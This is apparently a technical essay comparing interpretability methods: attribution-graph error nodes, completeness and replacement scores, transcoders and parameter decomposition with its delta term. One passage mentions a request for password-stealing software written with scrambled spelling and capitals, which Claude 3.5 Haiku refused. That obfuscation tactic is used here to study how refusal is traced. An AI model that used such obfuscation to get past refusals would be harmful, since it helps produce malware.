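An attribution graph shows this network with a node for each token embedding, each active feature and each error. It also has output nodes for the most likely next tokens, enough to cover 95 percent of the probability but no more than ten. Each MLP has one error node per token, and the 18-layer model has no MLP in its first layer, so its graph for a ten-token prompt has 170 error nodes.

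The edge from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ says how strongly one unit of that activation pushes the target. A feature with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to the target thus has an edge of 2. For a CLT, the weight is

$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\big)^{\top} J_{\ell \to t}\, W_{\text{enc},t}$$

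The first factor is the vector the source writes at layer ℓ, and the last is the direction the target reads from. The matrix *J* maps a vector from where the source writes to where the target reads. It sums all the routes through the residual stream and the attention heads, holding the recorded attention patterns and denominators constant.

An error node writes the vector *e* directly, so its edge is

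$$A_{e \to t} = e^{\top} J_{\ell \to t}\, W_{\text{enc},t}$$

The residual stream at any point is the sum of everything that earlier nodes have written to it, and each of those contributions has reached that point through linear steps. A feature takes the dot product of this sum with the direction it reads from. Its preactivation, the number it computes before applying its threshold, is therefore the sum of its incoming edges:

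$$h_t = \sum_{\text{embeddings}} A_{s \to t} + \sum_{\text{features}} A_{s \to t} + \sum_{\text{errors}} A_{s \to t}$$

The contributions to a feature's preactivation, including those from error nodes, add up to it exactly. If a feature receives 2 from an embedding, 1.5 from another feature and 0.8 from an error node, its preactivation is 4.3. However, a modest error can determine whether the feature is active. If the threshold is 4, the feature is active, but without the error its preactivation would be 3.5 and it would be off.

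The graphs that Ameisen and colleagues published make such contributions easy to find. In one example, the 18-layer model is given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completes the acronym with "DAG". One of the features involved promotes continuations such as "DA". Its two largest inputs are features for "digital" and "analyses", with strengths of 0.098 and 0.083. The third largest, at 0.071, is the error node at layer 12 on the token "N". The first two inputs make sense, and a reader can see that the third is unexplained.

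For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the errors matter less. A feature for discussions of basketball gets 0.201 from an earlier feature with the same meaning, while no error node contributes more than 0.039 in either direction.

### Two scores for what the features cover

To summarize a whole graph, Ameisen and colleagues first replace each edge with its absolute value and scale the edges so that the inputs to every node add up to 1. The strength of a path is then the product of the edges along it. If *A* is the matrix of scaled edges, the total strength of all paths between any two nodes is

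$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Here *A* covers paths of one step, $A^2$ covers paths of two steps, and so on. A node's influence $I_t$ is the total strength of its paths to the output nodes, weighted by the probabilities of those outputs. An output node's influence is its probability.

The completeness score looks at each node's immediate inputs. If $q_t$ is the share of node *t*'s input that comes from error nodes, then

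$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_t I_t\,(1 - q_t)}{\sum_t I_t}$$

The replacement score is computed over entire paths. Influence traced backward from the output always ends at a token embedding or an error node, because only these have no inputs. The score is the share of influence that ends at an embedding and has therefore passed through features alone.

A chain of three steps shows how far the scores can diverge. A token embedding feeds feature A, A feeds feature B, and B feeds the output. At each step, 80 percent of the input comes from the previous node in the chain and 20 percent from an error node. Completeness is 0.8, because that is the explained share at every node. The replacement score is

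$$0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.512$$

The other 0.488 comes from errors, with 0.2 entering at the output, 0.16 at B and 0.128 at A. Errors closer to the output contribute more because fewer steps reduce them.

Both scores use absolute values, which makes them somewhat strict. Suppose a feature receives 5 from other features, 1 from one error node and −1 from another. The errors cancel, so the preactivation equals the 5 from the other features, yet the explained share is 5/7, or about 0.71. Using signed values would be worse, because errors that cancel on one prompt could then hide a large gap in the explanation.

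### Published scores

On one prompt, which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 for a CLT with 10 million features and 0.78 for per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features. The replacement scores are 0.61 and 0.37. The two dictionaries explain nearly the same share of each node's input, but the CLT accounts for a much larger share of the end-to-end paths.

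Path length explains most of this gap. At 80 percent per step, a replacement score of 0.61 corresponds to a chain of about 2.2 steps, and at 78 percent, a score of 0.37 corresponds to about 4.0. These lengths are close to the averages Ameisen and colleagues measured on another prompt, which were 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph has a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, each of which can add error. The CLT puts them all in the first layer. That shortcut improves the score, but it may skip steps that the model takes.

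Averages over 260 prompts show the same pattern. Switching from per-layer transcoders to a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) improved results more than any other change in method. Larger dictionaries brought further substantial but diminishing gains.

Later work reported higher scores on other models. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released open-source software for training CLTs and tested it on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) fixes the total number of active features per token but lets the split between layers vary, and compares the results over 100 prompts.

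| Source | Dictionary | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | Per-layer transcoders, 10 million features | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Ameisen and colleagues | CLT, 10 million features | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Draye and colleagues | CLTs for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | about 0.95 | about 0.8 |
| *Cross-Layer TopK* | 360 active features, separate budget for each layer | 0.894 | 0.577 |
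| *Cross-Layer TopK* | 360 active features, one budget for all layers | 0.902 | 0.617 |

Rows from different sources are not directly comparable because the models, prompts and numbers of active features differ. Within *Cross-Layer TopK*, sharing the budget raised the completeness score by only 0.008 but the replacement score by 0.04, which is consistent with small gains multiplying along a path.

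The scores also provide information that reconstruction error does not. The CLTs of Draye and colleagues left 20 to 30 percent of the variance unexplained, but error nodes supplied only about 5 percent of the weighted input. The 18-layer model's CLT had a normalized error of 11.5 percent, but errors supplied 20 percent of the weighted input on the "telephone" prompt. An error's size alone does not determine whether it matters for a graph, because later features or the output must also read from its direction.

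A high replacement score means little without the number of active features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) builds graphs from the model's own neurons and notes that keeping all of them gives a replacement score of 1.0. Such a graph has no errors, but it is the long, polysemantic description that dictionaries are supposed to replace. The useful comparison is at equal sparsity, where the results are mixed. With 10 to 100 active units, transcoders from Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma models, scored higher than the strongest neurons, but another set of transcoders did not. Ameisen and colleagues had found a clearer advantage for transcoders over neurons on their 18-layer model. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, the dictionary with the worst reconstruction error had the second-highest replacement score, apparently because it used 452 active features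 per token, compared with 360 for the highest-scoring dictionary.

### A gap that shows on every prompt

Recording the error lets a researcher see, before trusting an explanation, how much of it depends on errors and at which tokens. The delta component of a parameter decomposition is one fixed matrix for all inputs, whereas an error node takes a new value at every layer and token. Error nodes can therefore show that a dictionary reconstructs activations well in one half of a prompt and badly in the other.

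The clearest example of why recording the error is useful comes from a failed analysis. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, which showed that the features related to refusal could not be traced to their source. Without error nodes, the same graph would have shown only a few weak features on those words, and a reader might have used them to explain the refusal.

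The scores also measure how much a graph loses when it is simplified. Complete graphs are too big to read, so Ameisen and colleagues prune them and count every pruned node as an error. For one acronym prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87. Their default setting cut the graph to 55 nodes and lowered its completeness to 0.70, while a stricter setting left 27 nodes and a completeness of 0.58.

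Other researchers apply the same rule to their own simplifications. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features that share a concept and uses versions of the scores that count only grouped features as explained. A forum post about the same work, *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, gives averages of 0.83 for completeness and 0.53 for replacement on two circuits that recall capital cities.

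Researchers have also applied the method to different kinds of models. Ameisen and colleagues applied it to a commercial model, and they estimate that training a CLT on one H100 processor would take about 210 hours for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and about 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter one. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) builds local replacement models from per-layer transcoders, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes error nodes in circuits for models that process images.

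The scores miss part of the gap because they cover only the MLPs, which the dictionary was supposed to replace. In the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model predicts "Sally" because attention heads find the word that followed "Aunt" earlier. The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it does not show why the model attended to that word. Since the frozen attention patterns are built into the edges, neither score measures this omission. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many cases it makes their graphs "essentially useless". Even a graph with a replacement score of 1.0 would therefore not show why information moved from one token to another.

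### Where the trail stops

An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming edges and no label. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that attribution graphs therefore look like full explanations when they are not, and that error nodes often carry a considerable share of the influence, especially on complex, rare or unfamiliar prompts. Ameisen and colleagues concede much of this, writing that error nodes "pop out of nowhere" and calling the mechanisms their dictionaries miss "dark matter".

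The objection is right about labels. A reader who knows that 20 percent of a feature's input is unexplained still can't tell whether that 20 percent is noise or the most important step in the computation. Large measured errors are a reason to distrust a graph, but small errors shouldn't be ignored just because they are small.

The missing inputs, by contrast, are a product of the method. The error at each layer is the MLP's output minus the transcoder's, and both depend on the residual stream, which depends on the prompt. The local replacement model holds this error constant. If a feature for Texas affects an MLP in a way that the transcoder misses, and that MLP then promotes "Austin", the graph shows this influence coming from an error node, with no link back to the Texas feature. The replacement score counts the whole path as unexplained, even though it started at a known feature. Some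 of the influence that graphs assign to errors probably has interpretable causes earlier in the model.

Ameisen and colleagues propose tracing the causes of the errors by attributing backward from error nodes. The nodes would still be uninterpretable, but a reader could see what influences them as well as what they influence. The calculation would be less exact, because an error depends on its inputs through the nonlinear MLP, and its incoming edges would have to be estimates like those of Marks and colleagues.

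Their other proposals aim to make the errors smaller, but results so far show drawbacks or limits for several of them. Larger dictionaries reduce errors but split features more finely, which can make a graph harder to summarize. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. One feature of the smallest CLT, which has 300,000 features, was active on six of the prompts, while almost half of the relevant features in the largest CLT were active on only one.

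Changes to the architecture can help without adding active features. The shared budget in *Cross-Layer TopK* does this, but the gain is modest and the paper still calls error nodes opaque. Another proposal is to train the replacement model more directly on its end-to-end behavior, so that it learns to avoid the errors that matter most. Draye and colleagues tried to optimize the replacement score itself and got unstable, noisy results, so they still train on reconstruction error. Ameisen and colleagues also suggest further training on the kind of text under study. This might have helped with the scrambled request for malware, where the CLT probably failed because it had seen so little similar text.

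## The case that an exact sum explains little by itself

An SAE's reconstruction plus its error equals the activation, and a parameter decomposition's learned subcomponents plus Δ equal the weight matrix, however bad the reconstruction or the subcomponents are. Both sums are exact because the last term is defined as whatever the other terms leave out. Even a random list of parts can be made to sum exactly this way. On this view, both methods have a leftover, and they differ in whether it is part of the activation or part of the weight matrix.

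### Exact sums that explain nothing

Developers of parameter decomposition have made large parts of this argument themselves. In *41*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025), Lee Sharkey, who worked on APD, SPD and VPD, pointed out that a single component equal to the whole network satisfies the sum. It also keeps the number of active components at one on every input. Only the requirement that components be simple rules it out.

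At the other extreme, each weight could be its own component. For the four-layer language model, excluding its token embeddings, that gives an exact sum of about 28 million components. Each component is as simple as possible, but there are as many of them as there are weights.

An exact sum is just as easy to get for activations. *Methodological disaster zone*, a Stanford text that discusses SAEs, attributes their losses to the pressure for sparsity and says a faithful reconstruction is basically achievable without it. For example, a trivial dictionary could give each of an activation's 768 coordinates two features, one for positive values and one for negative values. If the first two coordinates are 3 and −2, the dictionary records 3 units of the first coordinate's positive feature and 2 units of the second coordinate's negative feature. The reconstruction has no error, but about 768 of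 the 1,536 features are active on every token, and we learn nothing about the model from them.

A worthless decomposition can also be sparse. Braun and colleagues gave an example in the paper that introduced APD. Suppose the first *C* − 1 components are the weights of expert networks, each specialized in one task that the target network can do. They need not have anything in common with the way the target network does those tasks. One more component makes the sum exact:

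$$P_C = \theta^* - \sum_{c=1}^{C-1} P_c$$

A single expert is enough to match the target network's performance on any input, so the decomposition appears both exact and minimal.

In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues take this further by imagining a decomposition with one component for every training input. For each input *x*, they choose low-rank weights $\theta_x$ that give the same output as the original network, and count them as important on *x* only. A final component equals the original weights minus the sum of the others, and has an importance of 0 on every input. This decomposition reproduces the original output on all the training data with one important component at a time. But it is a lookup table that anyone could build without looking inside the network, and it would not generalize to new inputs.

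The final component also avoids the penalty on Δ, because Δ is zero once an ordinary component holds the leftover. VPD's subcomponents have rank one, so a single one could not hold the leftover, but 768 could, because any 768 by 3,072 matrix is a sum of at most 768 rank-one matrices. So a small Δ, like an exact sum, does not prove that a decomposition is good.

### The counterpart of an error node

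An explanation of a particular prompt uses only some of the subcomponents, so it has an error of its own. For one matrix and one input *x*, the original output and the output under masks are

$$Wx = \sum_c U_c\,(V_c^{\top}x) + \Delta x, \qquad W'x = \sum_c m_c\,U_c\,(V_c^{\top}x) + m_\Delta\,\Delta x$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives the error:

$$Wx - W'x = \sum_c (1-m_c)\,U_c\,(V_c^{\top}x) + (1-m_\Delta)\,\Delta x$$

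This vector is the closest counterpart of an error node, but it covers a single matrix, whereas an error node in an attribution graph covers a whole MLP. The sum over *c* comes from learned subcomponents that the masks weaken or remove, and the last term comes from weights that no subcomponent covers. Setting every mask to 1 eliminates the error but puts every subcomponent back into the explanation. In the four-layer model, more than 9,700 unimportant subcomponents can contribute to the error on an average token.

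A small matrix shows how much can end up in Δ. Suppose training has found two subcomponents, and Δ makes up the difference:

$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}}_{W} = \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{subcomponent 1}} + \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&0.9\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{subcomponent 2}} + \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix}}_{\Delta}$$

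| Input | Original output | From subcomponent 1 | From subcomponent 2 | From Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0.9) | (1, 0.1) |

On the input (1, 0), Δ contributes nothing and the first subcomponent produces the whole output. On (0, 1), Δ supplies all of the output's first coordinate and a tenth of its second.

This is hard to tell from the size of Δ. Its squared entries add up to 1.01, which is 17 percent of the total of 6 for the whole matrix. Yet leaving it out on the input (0, 1) gives a squared error of 1.01, about half the squared output of 2. An average over many inputs could hide the problem. If (0, 1) came up once in a thousand tokens and (1, 0) the rest of the time, the average squared error from leaving out Δ would be about 0.025 percent of the average squared output.

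Partial masks add to the error. On the input (1, 1), the original output is (3, 1). With the second subcomponent at half strength and Δ removed, the error is

$$0.5\begin{pmatrix}0\\0.9\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\0.1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0.55\end{pmatrix}$$

VPD trains on the final output, so errors in the hidden activations are normal. Under random masks, Bushnaq and colleagues measured a mean squared error of 0.41 in these activations, compared with 0.33 when they trained to reduce it directly. They do not aim for zero, because a perfect match would include the noise from idle circuits. Braun and colleagues trained APD to match some hidden activations, in case the components reached the right output by a different computation, but they call the right balance an open problem.

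### A remainder with known weights

While the masks stay fixed, the error of a masked matrix is linear in its input, so doubling *x* doubles the error. In the example, the contribution of Δ is always the second input coordinate times (1, 0.1). An SAE's error is not linear, because the formula for it changes whenever a feature crosses its threshold. A transcoder's error also depends on the nonlinear MLP it replaces.

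Linearity makes it possible to trace this remainder back through the matrix. Suppose a later part of the network reads the output along a direction *v*. The contribution of Δ to that reading is

$$v^{\top}\Delta x = (\Delta^{\top}v)^{\top}x$$

so $\Delta^{\top}v$ is the input direction responsible for it. If the later part reads only the first output coordinate, then *v* is (1, 0) and $\Delta^{\top}v$ is (0, 1), which means that the influence comes entirely from the second input coordinate. An error node in an attribution graph has no incoming edges, whereas a researcher could draw an edge into Δ and calculate its strength.

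This advantage is real but limited. The masks change from token to token, so the error is linear only for a fixed choice of masks. Later attention layers and MLPs also transform the error before it reaches the output. Most importantly, *W* was a linear map with known weights before anyone decomposed it, and nobody considered it explained. Similarly, a researcher can calculate exactly what Δ does to any input without knowing what it is for.

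### Why the parts must also be removable

Defenders of parameter decomposition can reply that the exact sum is only one requirement, since Δ and the unimportant subcomponents must also be removable in any combination. Braun and colleagues had already proposed this rule for APD's components to exclude the expert networks, and Bushnaq and colleagues use it to exclude the lookup table.

The same small matrix shows how the rule works. It has an exact decomposition into two parts, with no Δ:

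$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) each need one of these parts, while (1, 1) needs both. A lookup table would add a special part *L* for (1, 1), plus a part −*L* to restore the sum:

$$L = \begin{pmatrix}1.5&1.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Since *L* turns (1, 1) into the correct output (3, 1), every input now needs only one part. The sum is still exact, and removing all the unimportant parts together leaves the output correct. But on the input (1, 0), where the correct output is (2, 0), adding back only *L* gives (3.5, 0.5), and adding back only −*L* gives (0.5, −0.5). Testing the parts in different combinations therefore reveals the fault.

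VPD applies this test to the output of the whole model. In the earlier split of the matrix, removing Δ removes (1, 0.1) from the matrix's output on the input (0, 1). If later layers ignored the first coordinate, most of that change would not affect the model's output. If they used it, training would have to move the weights in Δ into the second subcomponent. That subcomponent would then equal the second part of the exact decomposition, and Δ would be zero.

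This reply concedes the original objection, because removability, not the sum, excludes the lookup table. The sum still ties the test to the original weights. With every mask at 1, the network under test is the original network. As the masks of the unimportant parts fall, the weights move gradually from the original to the short explanation, and the output must stay nearly the same all the way. Without the sum, the components could describe a different network that behaves the same. In SPD, Bushnaq and colleagues only trained the subcomponents to sum to the original weights, so the path starts close to the original network but not exactly at it.

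The two requirements together can also exclude a description that seems natural. If three features lie 120 degrees apart in a plane and a layer leaves its input unchanged, one could give each feature its own part, which copies the input's component along that feature's direction. The three parts add up to 1.5 times the identity matrix, so an exact sum needs a Δ of −0.5 times the identity. Removing this Δ makes every output 50 percent too large, so the decomposition fails. Two parts that copy perpendicular directions add up to the identity exactly.

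Someone who thinks in terms of features might see this as a fault in the rule. Braun and colleagues would say that the layer performs one operation on the whole plane, with no separate mechanisms to find. Their position depends on parameter linearity. They report that this assumption held approximately in all their toy models and that current theories of computation in superposition also seem to satisfy it.

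### Many exact sums for the same weights

Even among sums without a leftover, the weights alone do not determine the parts. The small matrix has at least two exact decompositions into rank-one pieces:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Each piece on the left reads one input coordinate, and each piece on the right writes one output coordinate. For data consisting of the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the left side is better because it needs only one piece for each input, while the right side needs both for (0, 1). For data consisting of (1, 0) and (1, −2), the right side is better because it needs only its second piece for (1, −2), while the left side needs both.

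Filan used a car to raise a similar issue. The steering wheel and the speedometer are both active whenever the car is moving, so APD might treat them as one component. Sharkey replied that this depends on which function of the car one wants to explain, and agreed that separating all the mechanisms requires looking at all the cases where one might be active without another.

Researchers also have some freedom in how they group the pieces. VPD has an optional step that merges subcomponents into larger components, and a setting, α, controls how readily it merges them. Suppose a decomposition has 10,000 subcomponents, and two of them are important equally often. By Bushnaq and colleagues' formula, an α of 10 merges the two if one is important on more than about 60 percent of the tokens where the other is. An α of 60 raises that threshold to about 90 percent. The components sum to the same weights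 at either setting. Bushnaq and colleagues say they did not tune α carefully, and they rarely used the merged components in their analyses.

Running the same method twice with different random seeds shows how much the result varies in practice. Bushnaq and colleagues compared pairs of runs using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They matched each object in one run with the most similar object in the other, then averaged the similarities.

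| Objects compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder features, trained layer by layer | 0.81 |
| CLT features, trained layer by layer | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoder features, trained on the model's output | 0.44 |
| CLT features, trained on the model's output | 0.35 |
| VPD read directions | 0.52 |
| VPD write directions | 0.48 |
| VPD subcomponents as whole matrices | 0.28 |
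| VPD subcomponents as whole matrices, before training | 0.01 |

The figures of 0.81 for transcoders and 0.28 for VPD measure different objects, so they can't be compared directly. The similarity of two rank-one matrices is the similarity of their read directions times the similarity of their write directions, so two subcomponents that match at 0.5 in both directions score only 0.25. A transcoder feature that matched at 0.81 in both directions would score about 0.65 as a matrix.

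Comparing single directions is fairer. In that comparison, VPD is still less consistent than transcoders trained in the usual way, layer by layer, but slightly more consistent than transcoders trained, like VPD, on the model's output. The training objective may therefore explain much of the difference. Matching the activations at every layer probably leaves a dictionary less freedom than matching only the final output.

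Δ makes every VPD decomposition add up exactly to the original weights, both before and throughout training. The last row of the table shows that subcomponents from different seeds have almost nothing in common before training, with a similarity of 0.01, and that training raises this to 0.28. The exact sum therefore cannot be what makes the runs agree.

The level of agreement between runs does not prove a decomposition right or wrong, and a method can make the same mistake on every run. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give these numbers. They suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions instead of one correct set of mechanisms, and that the same may be true of dictionaries. Sharkey told Filan that he had not decided whether a single true decomposition exists, and that the best explanation of a natural network may be the shortest and simplest one. If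 there are many equally good decompositions, a researcher who labels the subcomponents from one run is describing one exact sum among many, and a second run could produce a noticeably different list.

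## How much of the model's performance each method leaves out

Even if a network has many equally good decompositions, researchers can judge each one by how well its short explanations predict the network's output. The sizes of a delta component and a reconstruction error have no common unit, but researchers can measure how much worse the model's predictions get when either is left out. Poor predictions, as Bushnaq and colleagues point out, show that an explanation has missed important mechanisms or included spurious ones, although good predictions do not prove it right.

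### Removing parts of the four-layer model

Every test leaves the four-layer model's embedding matrix intact, so the results cover only the other 28 million of its 67 million weights. On an average token, 205 of the roughly 10,000 subcomponents in use, or about 2 percent, have an importance above zero. The second layer has 848 subcomponents in use and needs about 19 per token, while the fourth has 3,472 and needs 92.

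A subcomponent of an attention matrix has 1,536 numbers, and one of an MLP matrix has 3,840. The 205 subcomponents for a token therefore contain 0.3 to 0.8 million numbers, roughly 1 to 3 percent as many as the matrices they come from.

To see how well the model predicts with so little, Bushnaq and colleagues removed Δ and masked the subcomponents in several ways.

| What remains of the decomposed matrices | Validation loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
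|---|---|---|
| Everything (the original model) | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength, no Δ | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Subcomponents under random masks, no Δ | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0, at full strength | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1, at full strength | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each subcomponent scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5, at full strength | 3.02 | 8.0% |

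Validation loss is the cross-entropy loss on text held out from training. A loss of 2.71 means the model gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 6.7 percent, and a loss of 2.94 means about 5.3 percent. The count of 205 subcomponents per token is for the row with a loss of 2.94.

"Pretraining compute recovered" is the share of the original model's training compute that was needed to first reach a given loss. This model trained for 100,000 steps of equal size, so 11.8 percent means that the important subcomponents alone predict about as well as the original model did after 11,800 steps.

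The measure exaggerates small gaps in loss near the end of training, when the loss hardly changes. The last 18 percent of this model's training lowered its loss by only about 0.01, so leaving out Δ counts as losing 18 percent of the compute even though accuracy barely drops.

Most of the gap comes from omitting the many learned subcomponents that the importance network rated as unnecessary. Leaving out Δ raises the loss by 0.01, and then switching off every subcomponent with an importance of zero raises it by a further 0.22. Random masks, which leave those subcomponents at half strength on average, give a loss about midway between the losses before and after they are switched off. So the learned subcomponents together reproduce the model almost perfectly, but a short explanation that uses only the few selected for a given token does not. Each omitted subcomponent may have a small effect on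 its own. The 0.01 increase applies when all the subcomponents are present, and Δ could matter more once thousands of them are gone.

Dropping subcomponents with an importance between 0 and 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the loss, while dropping those between 0.1 and 0.5 adds another 0.07. Scaling each subcomponent by its importance does worse than keeping all the important ones at full strength, because a subcomponent with an importance of 0.6 then runs at 60 percent strength.

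The 12 percent figure therefore describes one compromise between a short explanation and an accurate one. Bushnaq and colleagues would like to replace the single importance value with a sliding cutoff. Researchers could then choose any description, from a rough one with few subcomponents to a long one that recovers the model's full performance.

### Why a better score could mean less

Bushnaq and colleagues warn that the scores in the rows where only important subcomponents remain become almost perfect if these tests are added to the training objective, but that this would not show that the decomposition had captured more of the model's computation. To score well, the subcomponents would only have to work in one fixed combination per token, which even a lookup table of the training data can do.

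VPD does not train directly on these combinations. A random draw has practically no chance of setting more than 9,700 masks to zero at once, so random training almost never covers the case that gives the loss of 2.94. Training on masks chosen by an optimizer does help. When Bushnaq and colleagues left those masks out, the loss was much worse in tests that set the unimportant subcomponents close to zero.

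This makes the loss of 2.94 more informative than a perfect score would be if training had aimed for it. The loss under random masks is harder to make artificially low, because the subcomponents have to work in many combinations.

A dictionary can also reconstruct activations perfectly without revealing any structure in the model. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) note in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that an infinitely wide autoencoder could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active feature. It would have a separate feature for every possible activation.

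### What dictionaries lose

Gao and colleagues also proposed the comparison with pretraining compute. They trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's residual stream, five-sixths of the way through the network, and replaced the true activations with the SAE's reconstructions. GPT-4's loss then rose to that of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute.

They wanted a new measure because the usual one was too lenient. It compares the loss with the SAE in place to the loss when researchers set the activation to zero:

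$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Setting the whole residual stream to zero ruins a model's predictions, so the denominator is large and even a poor reconstruction gets a high score. The SAE that recovered 10 percent of GPT-4's compute scored 98.2 percent on this measure. The four-layer model shows the same effect if the baseline is a model that guesses evenly among the 50,277 possible tokens, which has a loss of about 10.8. The 205 subcomponents then recover 97 percent of the loss, although they recover only 12 percent of the compute.

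Bushnaq and colleagues think VPD compares favorably with this SAE, because VPD recovers between 8 and 27 percent while decomposing a whole model, and the SAE replaces the activation at only one layer. This is weak evidence. The residual stream at that layer carries everything the earlier layers have passed on, so the SAE has to preserve far more than one layer's contribution. GPT-4 is also a much larger model, and Gao and colleagues found that larger models need larger autoencoders to reach the same error. Bushnaq and colleagues also caution that they assume both models used their training compute similarly well.

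The two percentages are also defined slightly differently. Gao and colleagues use the compute needed to train a model to the same loss, while Bushnaq and colleagues use the compute the original model had used when it reached that loss partway through training, before its learning rate had finished falling. A shorter run with a complete learning-rate schedule would probably reach the same loss with less compute, so VPD's percentages would be lower under the first definition.

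#### Matching the next token

The best-known figure for cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) comes from Ameisen and colleagues, who replaced all the MLPs in their 18-layer model with their largest CLT, without adding the reconstruction errors back. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 percent of the test prompts.

The choice of prompts affects this figure. Ameisen and colleagues sampled prompts at random but, to exclude "boring" tokens, kept only those where the original model predicted the correct token with less than 80 percent confidence. A match therefore also means that the replacement model got the token right. The filter removes every prompt that the original model got wrong, along with the easiest predictions, on which the two models would probably agree more often. It keeps many close calls, where a small change in probabilities can put another token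 first. Ameisen and colleagues call this a "hard" evaluation for a different reason: one error anywhere along the way can spoil the output.

Still, half of these predictions change even though this CLT's normalized reconstruction error, about 11.5 percent, seems modest. The match rate rose with the number of features and was higher for CLTs than for per-layer transcoders.

The figure remains a standard reference, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives it as about 50 percent of prompts from the Pile, a large public text collection. Some newer figures are much higher. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement model built from transcoders agreed with the original 0.6-billion-parameter model on 98.7 percent of tokens. That test used 50 prompts for each stage of the memory process under study, so it is weak evidence about ordinary text and does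 not show that transcoders have nearly closed the gap. Any such figure also depends on how researchers treat the errors, since adding them all back on a given prompt guarantees a perfect match.

#### Better predictions from worse reconstructions

A smaller reconstruction error does not always mean better predictions. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tests a much simpler replacement, which keeps only the most active neurons in each MLP. On Gemma 3 4B, this alone gave poor predictions and reconstructed the MLP outputs worse than their average would have. Passing the remaining neurons' output through one trained linear map per layer brought the model's predictions closer to the original's than transcoders did, as measured by KL divergence, even though the reconstruction error was still much higher. Further corrections lowered that error without improving the predictions. The overall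 pattern held for other models.

The paper concludes that some of what transcoders reconstruct is irrelevant to the model's behavior. However, the researchers trained the linear maps partly on KL divergence, which gave the neurons an advantage over any transcoder trained only to reconstruct activations. The result shows more firmly that an error of 11.5 percent, or of any other size, cannot be converted into an amount of lost performance without running the model.

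### Both methods on the same model

The most direct comparison uses a single model. Bushnaq and colleagues trained per-layer transcoders and CLTs on the four-layer model in the usual way, to reconstruct the MLP outputs at each layer, with an average of 8 to 64 active features per layer. They then replaced all four MLPs at once and measured how much the cross-entropy loss rose. At the same sparsity, VPD raised the loss less than either kind of transcoder.

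This test covers only the MLPs and differs from the evaluation in the table of masked losses, so subtracting a loss in one from a loss in the other would be meaningless.

Because the methods have different kinds of parts, Bushnaq and colleagues measured sparsity with three counts:

- The first is the number of active parts per module, where a module is a layer of a transcoder or a single weight matrix for VPD.
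- The second is the number of parts that help to produce one MLP's output. VPD needs two matrices for this, and a CLT also draws on features from earlier layers.
- The third is the total number of parameters in all the active parts.

The choice matters because the parts differ in size, even if each method has ten active parts per module. In this model, a per-layer transcoder feature has 1,536 numbers, 768 for reading and 768 for writing. A CLT feature in the first layer has 3,840 because it writes to all four layers, while one in the last layer has 1,536. A VPD subcomponent from an MLP matrix always has 3,840.

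| Count | Per-layer transcoders | CLT | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parts per module | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Active parts per MLP output | 10 | 25 on average | 20 |
| Active parameters in all four MLPs | about 61,000 | about 108,000 | about 307,000 |

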